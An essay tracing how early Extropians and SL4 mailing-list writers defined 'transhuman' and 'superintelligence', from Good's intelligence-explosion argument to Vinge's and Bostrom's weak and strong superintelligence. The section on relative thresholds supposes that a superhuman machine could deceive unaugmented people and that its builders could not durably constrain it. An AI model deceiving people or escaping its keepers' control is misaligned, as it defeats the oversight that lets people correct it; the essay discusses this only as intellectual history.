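# What early singularity writers meant by "transhuman" and "superintelligence", and why the threshold matters for AI safety

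## Who discussed smarter-than-human machines on the early mailing lists?

"Transhuman" and "superintelligence" are words for minds above the human level. In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small circle of programmers, philosophers and science-fiction readers used both words on two email discussion lists, Extropians and SL4, where they argued about what would happen after somebody built a machine smarter than its builders. Some defined the threshold by speed of thought or computing capacity, others by the range of things a mind can do, and others by a quality of thinking that extra speed would not supply. One writer could therefore call an imagined machine superintelligent while another considered it roughly human, and the two might then disagree about whether its makers could contain it or would have time to correct it. Some members of the circle later helped found AI safety, the study of how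 to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and brought these terms into the field.

### Good's argument of 1965

The central argument on both lists came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He developed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) from talks he began giving in 1962. The argument has three steps.

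I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines than any person could. He infers that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines keep improving machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

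Good attached a condition to that last sentence, that "the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay from which most list members took the word "Singularity". Organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good and several other retellings leave it out, so anyone who reads only the short version will miss that Good raised the problem of control together with the intelligence explosion. Even so, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so before the end of the twentieth century.

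Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. The machine must surpass humans in every intellectual activity, but the second step of the argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A program that far outdid all human engineers at machine design would start the process even if it could not hold a conversation, though it would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition. Good had suggested a narrower threshold in 1951, when he guessed that a machine would pass from a man's intellectual inferior to his superior at about the point where it could do its own programming.

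The argument for an explosion also requires that the difficulty of finding improvements not grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. List members recognized this. In *Singularity Analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Max More, the founder of the Extropian movement, and allowed that More could be right about a bottleneck. Yudkowsky described a self-improving program's progress as an interaction between its intelligence, efficiency and power, and he conceded that progress could stall, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". He thought a lasting stall unlikely but called this view a guess.

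### From Extropians to SL4

The Extropians list grew out of a magazine. The philosopher More, who had moved from Britain to California, and a friend who used the name T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988, in fifty copies. According to Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, an email list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994, and a website in 1996 that soon absorbed the magazine. The Extropy Institute, the movement's formal organisation, dates from 1992, slightly later than the list it ran. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In Krieger, Forste and colleagues' *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, More defines it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other good things, so the term describes an attitude more than a computable quantity.

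Machine intelligence was one of many interests on the list, alongside life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival), nanotechnology and the abolition of government. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of the members, called this mixture libertarian transhumanism. He disliked its indifference to the people the technology would leave behind, and quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

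By 1999 some members of the Extropians list wanted a narrower one. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999), then nineteen, reported three standing complaints about Extropians: too little talk of what to do now, too few people with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His remedy was a list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. Membership required approval, and debating whether a given future was desirable in principle was banned. According to Goertzel, discussions there led to the Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky and others set up in July 2000.

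SL4, a separate and longer-lived venture, was running by March 2000 at the latest. On 2 April 2000, Greg A, who ran a small software company, sent the list a reply that quoted a message posted there on 12 March. That message forwarded a newspaper story about the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that new technologies might bring about something like human extinction. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* therefore puts the founding too late, at "around 2001". The exact day usually given, 6 February 2000, comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, whose compiler took it from the first email in the list's archive. The March message is consistent with that date but doesn't prove it.

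SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", a level on Yudkowsky's scale of future technologies, which ranks them by how much they unsettle people. Level 0 describes ordinary people, who are comfortable with the technology of the day. Level 1 includes virtual reality, level 2 includes medical immortality and interplanetary travel, level 3 includes nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI, and level 4 includes the Singularity and minds far above ours. According to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a person's own level is the one they can face with "calm acceptance", while the levels below it seem boring and those above it seem flaky. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early participant recalls that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't reason coherently about technology too many levels above what they already knew, and that he split SL4 off from Extropians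 to discuss such technology properly.

The scale grades people by what they can discuss calmly. It also implies a dividing line for machines, because human-equivalent AI sits a full level below the minds that SL4 existed to discuss. The scale does not specify what would put a particular machine on one side or the other.

### The people who recur

In 1998 Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, tried to organize a more disciplined discussion of Vinge's idea. He complained that in thousands of conversations on the subject, people had wandered too widely to examine any one point. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list. Hanson left readers to judge whether it had worked.

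His list of invitees is a fair guide to the circle. It included Good, More, Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler, Hal Finney and Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce that year; he also wrote the definition of superintelligence that later authors quote most. Drexler, an engineer, had made the case for molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and co-founded the Foresight Institute. Finney was a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP and was one of the mailing list's more careful correspondents. Yudkowsky was the youngest of the regulars and the most determined to build a smarter-than-human machine himself. Billy Brown, who was not invited, posted often in the late 1990s and argued in detail about how AI would develop. He is included in this history only because of his mailing list messages.

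### Uploads, seeds and brain-sized computers

List members took a handful of ideas for granted.

An upload is a human mind copied from a brain to a computer. Krieger and colleagues describe two routes. In one, researchers map the brain's network of neurons in enough detail to model it numerically, if necessary neuron by neuron. In the other, tiny computers gradually replace the neurons of a living brain, without interrupting consciousness or creating a duplicate. The word comes from computer networks, where people upload files to a machine with more capacity. Krieger and colleagues expected the new hardware to run a mind hundreds to thousands of times faster than the brain had. Uploads matter to the dispute over definitions because an upload starts with an ordinary person's range of abilities and at first differs only in speed.

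Goertzel gives the plainest description of a seed AI: a programmer writes a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that can change its own code, and the program then makes itself smarter and smarter. This is Good's argument with a lower starting requirement, since the first machine only has to be able to improve itself and keep doing so, not surpass anyone.

Krieger and colleagues give two meanings for "singularity." The first is the moment when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down, which can happen only once in history. The second, which they credit to Vinge's fiction, is the horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. They remark that this horizon should recede as one approaches it. Vinge's essay defines the term more firmly, with superhuman intelligence as the essential element, and this became the usual sense. In that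 sense, the singularity is the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the change in history expected to follow.

Computing capacity is the amount of elementary work that hardware can do in a second. Many list members hoped it would tell them when machines would reach the human level, and the FAQ has a worked example from about 1998:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses (connections) that fire at a peak of 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second.
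- A 300 MHz, 64-bit chip handles 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second.
- About 100 personal computers cost as much as hiring one engineer, and together they manage about 2 × 10¹².

The brain therefore leads by a factor of about 50,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, sixteen doublings would close the gap in 32 years, around 2030. Krieger and colleagues report a similar year, 2035, as the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity.

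The calculation is easy to follow but very sensitive to its inputs. It assumes that every synapse fires at its peak rate. If synapses instead averaged ten firings a second, the brain's total would fall a hundredfold and computers would catch up about thirteen years sooner. The calculation also compares the brain with a hundred computers, because it is about wages. Compared with a single computer, the brain has about five million times the capacity, and the computer would catch up about thirteen years later. Neither adjustment addresses the larger problem, that the figures describe only hardware. Without a suitable program, a computer that processed 10¹⁷ bits per second would be no smarter than earlier ones.

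### Arguing by email

Email allowed an objection to arrive within hours, and people usually quoted the other person's message and answered it passage by passage. In a typical quarrel, in November 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) objected to a temporary approval procedure that More had introduced to keep troublemakers off the Extropians list. He quoted More and answered that the barrier would kill the list, which was mainly useful as a meeting place for futurists, and that it would be better to have moderators who were less shy of using their powers. He ran his own lists this way. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. His rules for the Singularitarian list had been even stricter. An article could draw a response and the author could answer it, but the exchange then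 had to stop unless somebody wrote a full counter-article and waited at least a week to post it.

These rules only worked if newcomers could catch up elsewhere, so members wrote shared reference works. Half a dozen people answered the questions in the Extropian FAQ, each signing with initials. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom compiled. Writers posted longer works online as numbered drafts and revised them in response to criticism. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) had reached version 1.0.10 when he added a note that the founding of the Singularity Institute had made much of it obsolete. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length treatment of how to make an AI benevolent, included a FAQ, a glossary of more than forty pages and a version history.

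Arguing on the mailing lists exposed flaws in an idea quickly, but it was a poor way to settle a definition. No editor made writers use a word the same way as each other, or the same way from year to year. Goertzel noticed that More and Moravec did not necessarily agree with each other or with their own past opinions.

### What survives

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the original discussions, hosts a public copy of the Extropians archive. In March 2026 a programmer who found that copy hard to navigate released *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The messages run from 1996 to 2003, and the public archive has nothing from 1991 to 1995. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. By one account the agreement covered everything before 1998, but posts from 1996 and 1997 have become public anyway. A mirror of the SL4 list, by contrast, goes back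 to its first months. The Singularitarian list was semi-confidential by design, and members were not to quote a post unless its sender had marked it public.

Reference pages have a different weakness. Their owners kept editing them, so a definition may be older or newer than the sentences around it. For example, the surviving selection from the Extropian FAQ compares brains with the computers of 1998, but a few paragraphs later it mentions clock speeds levelling off at about 5 GHz, which its host must have added years afterwards.

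The archives are therefore good evidence of what people wrote in the late 1990s, but they don't reliably show who thought of it first. The earliest surviving use of a term may repeat one from a private message in 1992 or a conversation at the 1994 conference. The archives also don't show what subscribers who never posted thought. These gaps in the record are most troublesome for the years just after Vinge's 1993 essay, when list members were first deciding what to call the machines he had described.

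## What did "transhuman" mean, and how did it come to describe machines?

Members of the Extropians list borrowed "transhuman" from writers who had applied it to people, and used it for the machines Vinge had described. For several years both uses appeared on the list, sometimes in messages by the same person. A transhuman person was someone on the way to becoming more than human, while a transhuman machine had already surpassed human ability.

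### A person in transition

The biologist Julian Huxley wrote the essay "Transhumanism" in 1956. He wanted people to build a better environment and hinted that humanity might eventually become a new species, but he still pictured "man remaining man but transcending himself". Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* faults him for that phrase. Max More, who published his own definition of transhumanism in 1990, expected people to eventually stop being human and become "posthuman", free of the limits set by evolution.

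Robert Ettinger, the founder of the cryonics movement, referred to transhumans in *Man into Superman* (1972). In the same year, the futurist FM-2030, formerly F. M. Esfandiary, wrote the final chapter of the collection *Woman, Year 2000*. He had been teaching similar ideas at the New School in New York since 1966, and the Extropians inherited his version. According to Bostrom (2003), who compiled an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, FM-2030 used the word as shorthand for "transitional human". The signs of being one included prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, androgyny, in vitro fertilization and a lack of religious belief, none of which measures how well a person thinks. Bostrom couldn't see why a person who travels a lot or has had plastic surgery is any closer to being posthuman than anybody else.

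The FAQs kept the idea of transition and dropped the checklist. The Extropy Institute defines a transhuman as "a human in transition" and considers people transhuman to the extent that they want to become posthuman and act on it. Bostrom calls the transhuman an intermediate form between human and posthuman, but says the concept is too vague to settle whether modern medicine and information technology have already made us transhuman. The surviving entry in the older Extropian FAQ, by Krieger and colleagues, explains the word through transhumanism, an outlook that calls for optimism and an affinity with new technology, and doesn't describe a transhuman being. But the website's owner reworded that entry from More's outline, so it is weak evidence of what the original said.

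"Transhuman" already had another meaning in ordinary English. A *Reader's Digest* dictionary of 1966 defines it as "surpassing; transcending; beyond", and a Webster's of 1983 as "superhuman". The Extropy Institute mentions both definitions but dismisses them as incomplete and out of date. But either fits a very capable machine better than "transitional human" does.

### Defining the movement in October 1998

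Bostrom and Hanson had been privately discussing how to define transhumanism, and Bostrom suggested they continue in public. Hanson proposed defining it as the idea that new technology will probably change the world so much, within a century or two, that our descendants "will in many ways no longer be 'human'". His definition covers only what people expect to happen, not whether they welcome it.

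Hanson defended the omission with a puzzle. If values were the core of transhumanism, he asked, where were the people who expected the same enormous changes and thought them terrible? He offered three explanations for how few there seemed to be:

- People might disagree much more about facts than about values, so that anyone who accepted the forecast would usually welcome it too. (Hanson wrote the comparison the other way round, but his inference needs it this way.)
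- Pessimists might prefer to think about the present, which would leave the optimists to do the talking.
- Most people might believe whatever suits their wishes, so that those who would hate such a change conclude that it won't happen.

Hanson thought the first of these favoured a definition that left out values. Bill Joy made the puzzle easier to understand in 2000, because he expected enormous change and dreaded it. Under Hanson's wording, Joy would nearly count as a transhumanist.

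Mike Lorrey, another regular on the list, objected that a statement of Yudkowsky's was too absolute. He preferred to treat transhumanity as a state that an individual is in "relative to the current or past population". He argued that large numbers of people will remain unaugmented even when uploads and superhuman AIs are common, so applying the word to the whole species would be misleading. Hanson called this reasonable and revised his definition to refer to "we or many of our descendants", allow a few centuries, and add that the change was probably not a bad thing. Lorrey's point explains the word "many", but Hanson gave no reason in that message for adding the value judgement, which undid the feature he had argued for. The Extropy Institute's FAQ later quoted Hanson's original definition.

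In Yudkowsky's definition, technology would improve the human body and mind. Hanson asked why he had left out everything else that transhumanists hoped to improve. Yudkowsky replied that plenty of people talked about star drives, but only improvement of "the core self" makes anything trans-*human*. He also wanted the definition to cover beings ranging from long-lived humanoids to "Jupiter Brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers. In his revised wording, we or our descendants may, in five years or five hundred, transcend so many limitations that we will "no longer be recognizably human".

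### Do contact lenses count?

In August 2001 a thread titled "Heresy" turned into an argument about who was already transhuman. Yudkowsky had urged people to use such a "loaded and powerful word" as conservatively as possible. Natasha Vita-More, an artist who had been writing about transhumans since the early 1980s, told him to be careful about reinventing terms to suit himself.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that she had a larger stake in the word than he did, but argued that its definition should change if it covered people who wear contact lenses. Someone who says "I am transhuman" may mean only that he wears lenses, but most listeners will hear a claim to be their "evolutionary superior". The movement would then be boasting about its members when it should be seeking something they admit they lack. Half an hour later, he added that he was arguing about an open issue, not claiming to have settled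 it.

Vita-More answered that English already had a word for people who seek to become transhuman, "transhumanist". She called the contact lens a small historical step towards augmenting the senses, but did not claim that lenses alone made someone transhuman. She offered a better example, a marathon runner with one or two robotic legs that he experiences as part of his body, and wrote that he "is certainly transhuman". In another message, she explained that "trans" stands for transition and that a transhuman has the same DNA as any other human.

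A member who posted as "Reason" questioned where Vita-More drew the line, asking how a contact lens differs from a screwdriver when both are tools that extend what a body can do. Vita-More replied that a person who uses a hammer one day and receives a nanotechnological body two days later becomes transhuman only when the new body arrives. Reason agreed that this was common sense but wanted to know the principle behind it, since the new body is also a tool and its owner could give it up as easily as the hammer. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, accepted Vita-More's meaning and concluded, "So we are all transhumans on this bus."

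The next day two other regulars proposed very different boundaries. Eugene Leitl reserved the word for beings so modified, or so completely "designed from scratch", that nobody could connect them with the human body plan of the last few hundred thousand years. No such beings existed. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience researcher, thought Leitl was describing posthumans. The definition on Sandberg's website, which he credited to More, applied "transhuman" to someone who actively prepares to become posthuman and takes every current option for self-enhancement. Under this definition, someone with an artificial heart is a cyborg, but is transhuman only if the operation is part of a deliberate plan. Sandberg admitted that requiring "every" option was too strict, because he didn't have time for them all himself.

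Yudkowsky had some support for his argument from emotional force, which is about how outsiders will react. Russell Blackford, an Australian writer, thought that Vita-More was probably right about the word's history and Yudkowsky right about the problem of presentation. He doubted that anybody could keep the meaning fixed once the word spread. Bostrom also complains in his FAQ about reporters who write that transhumanists "claim to be transhuman". The risk of sounding arrogant is a reason to use the word sparingly, but it isn't evidence of where human ability ends.

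Yudkowsky gave a better reason that afternoon. He wrote that contact lenses belong to a long trend of physical enhancement that began with wooden legs, and that experience with this trend was reassuring because people feared each device, then found it useful, and the price came down. But he used "transhuman" almost exclusively to mean a transhuman mind. An ape may lift more than he can without being transhuman, and a creature with a tail, four arms and a human psychology is "a human in a funny suit". Since nobody had any experience of minds above the human level, the good record of artificial limbs and lenses provided no evidence about such minds. He overstated that record when he wrote that physical enhancement has "basically no drawbacks", but his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even a perfect record would be poor evidence about a mind that can out-plan its makers.

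His test also left the body out of the definition. In 1998 he had asked what a human is "but a body and a mind", and in 2001 he wrote that "a human is a human mind". If only the mind counts, a computer program can be transhuman just as a person can.

### "Coding a Transhuman AI"

Yudkowsky had been using "transhuman" for programs since at least 1998. On 7 September that year, six weeks before the exchange with Hanson, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced a long, unfinished technical document on how to build one. The document's joking alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". A seed AI starts below the human level, while "Power" was Vinge's fictional name for a mind vastly beyond all of humanity together, so "transhuman" covered the whole range between them.

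About an hour later Yudkowsky announced *Singularity Analysis*, which drew its conclusions from the longer work. In the announcement, the opening section is called "Human-equivalence and transhumanity" and is about whether human-level AI implies superhuman AI. Transhumanity here is the next level above human-equivalence, which a machine either has or hasn't reached, so the word doesn't describe anyone "in transition".

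Yudkowsky meant the document as the design for a real project. In December 1998, Billy Brown argued to him that a seed AI's goal system had to be purely rational, because no group of people could impose lasting artificial constraints on such a complex self-modifying system, and Yudkowsky enthusiastically agreed. Brown then asked why anyone should build a seed AI, and Yudkowsky answered that it was mainly to get there before the nanotechnologists, whose self-replicating machines he expected to destroy the world within a few years. When a reader asked in June 1999 whether he had started building the AI, he called it his life goal. The second version of the document followed in May 2000. In the announcement, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he promised to explain how to build a self-improving AI and proclaimed that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", though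 he also described the document as only a beginning.

*The Plan to Singularity* uses "transhuman" in the new sense to set the goal of an engineering project. Yudkowsky wants the seed AI to go on redesigning itself "until transhuman ability is reached", so that at least one transhuman exists with enough power to prevent catastrophe and decide what to do next. The plan defines this level of ability only by what the machine must be able to do for the world.

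### What a level of ability needs

If "transhuman" describes someone in transition, it doesn't need a lower limit. People can be slightly transhuman, or transhuman in intention, and it matters little whether a particular person qualifies. Felix Ungman, who wanted to use the word for the process of becoming posthuman, was content to conclude that there had been transhumans since the beginning of mankind.

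A level of ability is only useful if it has a lower limit, and to set one, a writer has to specify which abilities count, how large the lead must be, and whom the machine must surpass. The choice of abilities matters even for early programs. In his plan, Yudkowsky praised Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, as the best seed AI at the time. In fields from game-playing to circuit design, it had done at least one thing that no human had done. If a single superhuman result were enough, Eurisko would already have been transhuman, but Yudkowsky did not call it that.

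The four definitions from the 2001 thread differ on both people and machines. Only Yudkowsky applied his own definition to AI, so the other entries in the right-hand column are inferences from what each person wrote.

| Whose definition | What makes a being transhuman | Runner with robotic legs | Program far more intelligent than any person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vita-More | A human in transition, with human DNA | Yes | No |
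| Sandberg, after More | Deliberate preparation to become posthuman | Only if the legs are part of a plan | Unclear: written for people |
| Leitl | No recognizable connection with the human body plan | No | Yes, if designed from scratch |
| Yudkowsky | A mind above the human level | No | Yes |

Bostrom writes in his FAQ that posthumans could be "completely synthetic artificial intelligences". A machine that Yudkowsky would call a transhuman AI could therefore be posthuman in Bostrom's vocabulary, where "transhuman" means a stage between human and posthuman. A seed AI that has just started running is also hard to classify. Yudkowsky would not yet call it transhuman, because it is below human level. But it is in transition and does everything it can to enhance itself, which is close to Sandberg's description of a transhuman person. A reader who applied that description to machines would call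 the program transhuman long before it could outwit anyone.

### Measured against whom?

Two weeks before the argument over contact lenses, Yudkowsky had made fun of relative definitions. In Yudkowsky (2001), *Transneanderthalism*, he calls himself a "transneanderthal but not yet a postneanderthal" and looks forward to more extreme forms of transneanderthal existence. Every living person counts as a transneanderthal if the standard is Neanderthals. Lorrey saw the opposite danger in Leitl's joke, writing that if people go on calling themselves human however much they augment themselves, "then nobody will ever be transhuman".

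Lorrey's 1998 phrase, "the current or past population", has both problems. A past population is a fixed standard that later generations may far exceed. The current population sets a standard that rises as people are enhanced, so a machine could stop being transhuman without changing.

This matters for an argument like the one Brown and Yudkowsky agreed on. In terms of the threshold, the argument is that people can't durably constrain a transhuman machine and a seed AI will become transhuman, so its builders must get its goals right beforehand. Suppose one score could measure ability, with unenhanced people at 100, a machine at 130 and its enhanced keepers at 150. The machine is transhuman compared with the people of 2001, but people may still be able to constrain it, because its keepers can out-think it. If the keepers are the standard instead, the machine isn't transhuman and the argument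 doesn't apply to it. Its builders may still need to get its goals right beforehand, though. Lorrey expected many people to remain unaugmented, and the machine could deceive them if it reached them, since they would still score 100.

A relative definition of "transhuman" can support the argument as long as the word means the same thing in both premises. The machine should be compared with the people who have to control it, and with anyone it could use against them, at the time it reaches that level. Its lead over some other group, or over people of an earlier decade, is only indirect evidence about control. A relative definition would work less well in a rule that merely told builders to stay below the "transhuman" level, because the rule would permit more and more powerful machines as the best-enhanced people improved, whether or not everyone else did.

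How much it matters that the threshold moves depends on when transhuman AI arrives. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, and he thought AI would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. If he was right about the order, the first people to face a transhuman machine would be much like his readers, and the threshold would hardly have moved. Over the few centuries that Hanson allowed, it could move a long way. Yudkowsky later distinguished weak transhumanity, a lead like Einstein's over an average person, from strong transhumanity, a lead like a human's over a chimpanzee. This distinction indicates how large a lead he had in mind, but leaves open which people the machine has to surpass.

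## Is superintelligence a faster mind or a different kind of mind?

A machine could outdo a person by thinking the same kind of thoughts faster, or by thinking in ways no person can. Vinge (1993) called the first case, a human-equivalent mind running faster, "weak superhumanity". He called the second "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what. Yudkowsky's similar terms, weak and strong transhumanity, describe how far a mind surpasses humans, whether through speed or better thinking.

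### The fast dog

Vinge used the distinction in an argument with Eric Drexler about whether people could confine a superhuman machine. Weak superhumanity was enough for his side of the argument, but he didn't want readers to think that superintelligence was only a matter of speed. He asked them to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no, since extra time wouldn't enable a dog to learn algebra.

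In the original symposium paper, Vinge added in parentheses that if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first and then ran it fast, "we might see something different". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly shorter version published in *Whole Earth Review*, omits this aside. The aside limits the example to minds whose design is fixed. Speed alone does not improve such a mind, but it might improve one that can change its own design.

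Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that thinking about the strong one would produce the best guesses about the future. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Such minds would certainly be strange. The dog example had led his readers to expect that they would also reach insights closed to people, but Vinge did not show this.

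The distinction came up on the Extropians list in January 1998. Doug Bailey had asked what use transhumanity would be if AI succeeded, and suggested that it would matter about as much as "trans-raccoonism" does today. Charlie Stross, a British science-fiction writer, asked in reply which sort of AI Bailey meant, and summarized Vinge's essay. A weakly superhuman AI might do a month of thinking in a few minutes, but it would be no better at thinking than a person with the same information and the same amount of experienced time. A strongly superhuman AI would be to us as we are to a dog or a squirrel.

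Stross also credited Vinge with the idea that the weak kind of superintelligence comes first. In that account, if human-equivalent minds can produce something better in kind, the weak kind then probably builds the strong kind sooner than onlookers expect. Vinge's essay is less definite. He wrote that once people can make a human-equivalent machine, more intelligent ones will follow shortly, but he did not say that the first improvement would be in speed.

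In *FAQ*, an entry posted to the list on 5 August, Bostrom (1998) replaced "superhumanity" with "superintelligence", and his terms are the ones that lasted. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain run at an accelerated clock speed, perhaps after uploading. Strong superintelligence is also "qualitatively superior". Where Vinge had asked a question about a dog's mind, Bostrom stated flatly that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. He was more careful about whether there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed. He wrote only that "some people think" so, and warned that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

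His entry defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Whether a sped-up upload of an ordinary person qualifies depends on how one measures performance, since she might produce more in a day of outside time than any living scientist, even though each of her thoughts would be as ordinary as before. Vinge made much the same point in the September 1998 debate, arguing that people who were merely sped up would not become much greater "within themselves", but that to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist".

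### What speed alone would do

Bostrom's example was an upload running a thousand times faster than a biological brain. It would have about 2.7 years of thought in one outside day. If someone took ten seconds to ask it a question, it would have nearly three hours to think before they finished speaking.

Other writers imagined different speeds, and the differences are large.

| Speed compared with a person | Thought in one outside day | Outside time for a year of thought |
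|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (Bostrom) | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| About 10,000 times (Stross's month in a few minutes) | 27 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times (Vinge) | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |

Vinge doubted that a mind that never improved could use that much extra time for long. He wrote that a weakly superhuman entity would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, which at his speed is tens of thousands of years of experience. He didn't give the reason there, but later in the essay he says that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He made the same point in an interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), saying that people don't have enough depth to take advantage of 10,000 years. At Bostrom's more modest speed, 10,000 years of thought would take ten outside years, so an upload would have plenty of time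 to act before it reached that limit.

Yudkowsky thought that speed was enough to transform the world. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, had argued that companies were already superintelligences. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company builds them. In *Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) wanted to reserve "superintelligence" for something "a LOT greater than human", which excluded corporations. But he also considered a superintelligence that was no smarter than an ordinary corporation but ran a thousand times faster. It could still produce a year of technological progress every few hours. He added that this would be "an enormously wrenching change" even if machines never improved themselves.

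His figure is right for the thinking, since a year divided by a thousand is just under nine hours. (In the same paragraph he compresses ten thousand years of change into hours, which would take a speedup in the millions.) But a corporation also builds prototypes, waits for deliveries and runs tests, and faster thinking doesn't shorten these. If thinking takes up 90 percent of a project and physical work the other 10 percent, thinking a thousand times faster finishes the project only about ten times sooner. If thinking is 99 percent of it, the gain is about ninetyfold. The project finishes a thousand times sooner only if everything else the company depends on speeds up as much as the thinking.

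Yudkowsky answered this in another message that week, writing that Drexler's work on nanotechnology had convinced him that fast machinery was possible, though he had only an amateur's grasp of it. His claim about the fast corporation therefore depends as much on molecular manufacturing, or something equally fast, as on AI.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of fifteen posts from the debate, also includes a historical objection to arguments from speed. Hanson observed that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years though the human brain ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. Hanson's evidence is a good reason to distrust any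 simple formula that ties progress to clock speed. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's example, because he imagined speeding up a company's whole staff, whereas twentieth-century computers sped up a few tasks while the staff still thought at the old rate.

Yudkowsky treated a gain in speed alone as the least that could happen. He called a similar scenario of his own a "pessimistic projection" because it left out any improvement in intelligence. Used as a minimum, the speed case doesn't require a definition of a better kind of mind.

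### Could enough people with enough time match it?

On 14 September 1998, in *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, Bailey asked whether there was a better kind of mind to define. "SI" stands for superintelligence, "HI" for human-level intelligence, and ">HI" for an augmented human-level mind. Bailey granted that a superintelligence would reach milestones sooner, but asked whether it would reach more of them in total, and whether it could do anything that billions of people could not do with enough time and resources.

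Bailey imagined putting a superintelligence in a room in 1600 with everything Europeans then knew of physics, including the work of Brahe, Galileo and Copernicus. It would have to invent calculus, find Newton's laws and eventually arrive at Einstein's general relativity. He expected it to finish well before 1915, but people did get there by then, through what he called a longer and more tedious process. He concluded that the machine would be more efficient but "not necessarily more profoundly intelligent". At Bostrom's speedup, those 315 years of European physics would take about four months, not counting the time physicists spent waiting for observations.

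The example only covers a discovery that people have made, so it can't show that people could make every discovery. Bailey could not think of anything a superintelligence might do that people never could, but he admitted that such a feat might be so far beyond us that we couldn't identify it. If so, his failure to think of one isn't evidence either way.

Bailey then asked whether modern people are already superintelligent. He imagined a Roman philosopher who is given Bostrom's definition and asked to test members of the list. They would use the scientific method and other tools invented since his time, and with laptops they could multiply 90-digit numbers without visible effort. The philosopher might well decide that they were much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bailey called this "virtual SI" and thought the hunter-gatherers of 20,000 BC would have taken us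 for gods.

Yudkowsky's message about the fast corporation was partly a reply to this. He divided history into "Speed Phases", from hunting and gathering through farming and printing to industry and beyond, each with its own pace of change. He used "Horizon" for the difficulty people in one phase have in understanding a later one, and reserved "Transcendence" for the remaking of the world by superintelligences. The Roman's case is a Horizon. The distinction gives the two cases different names, but it doesn't explain why a Roman's bafflement should differ from ours.

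Bostrom gave a reason the same evening, using psychologists' distinction between crystallized intelligence, which depends on knowledge and conceptual tools, and fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power. A gifted child brought from ancient Rome to the present and educated here would be able to do whatever we can do, because we are ahead of her parents mostly in crystallized intelligence. If somebody moved us into an age of superintelligences, no amount of education would make us their equals, because they would also surpass us in fluid intelligence. Bostrom noted that this line isn't sharp either.

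The Roman philosopher therefore set the wrong test, because he measured what people could do with their education and machines instead of asking whether his own children could learn to do it. Bostrom's thought experiment distinguishes superintelligences from people who merely know more, but it doesn't distinguish weak superintelligence from strong, because education can't make an ordinary brain run a thousand times faster either. That distinction requires the condition in Stross's summary, that both minds have equal information and equal subjective time. A person who had 2.7 years for each of the upload's days would keep up with it if it were only faster. If the person still fell behind, the other mind would be better in kind.

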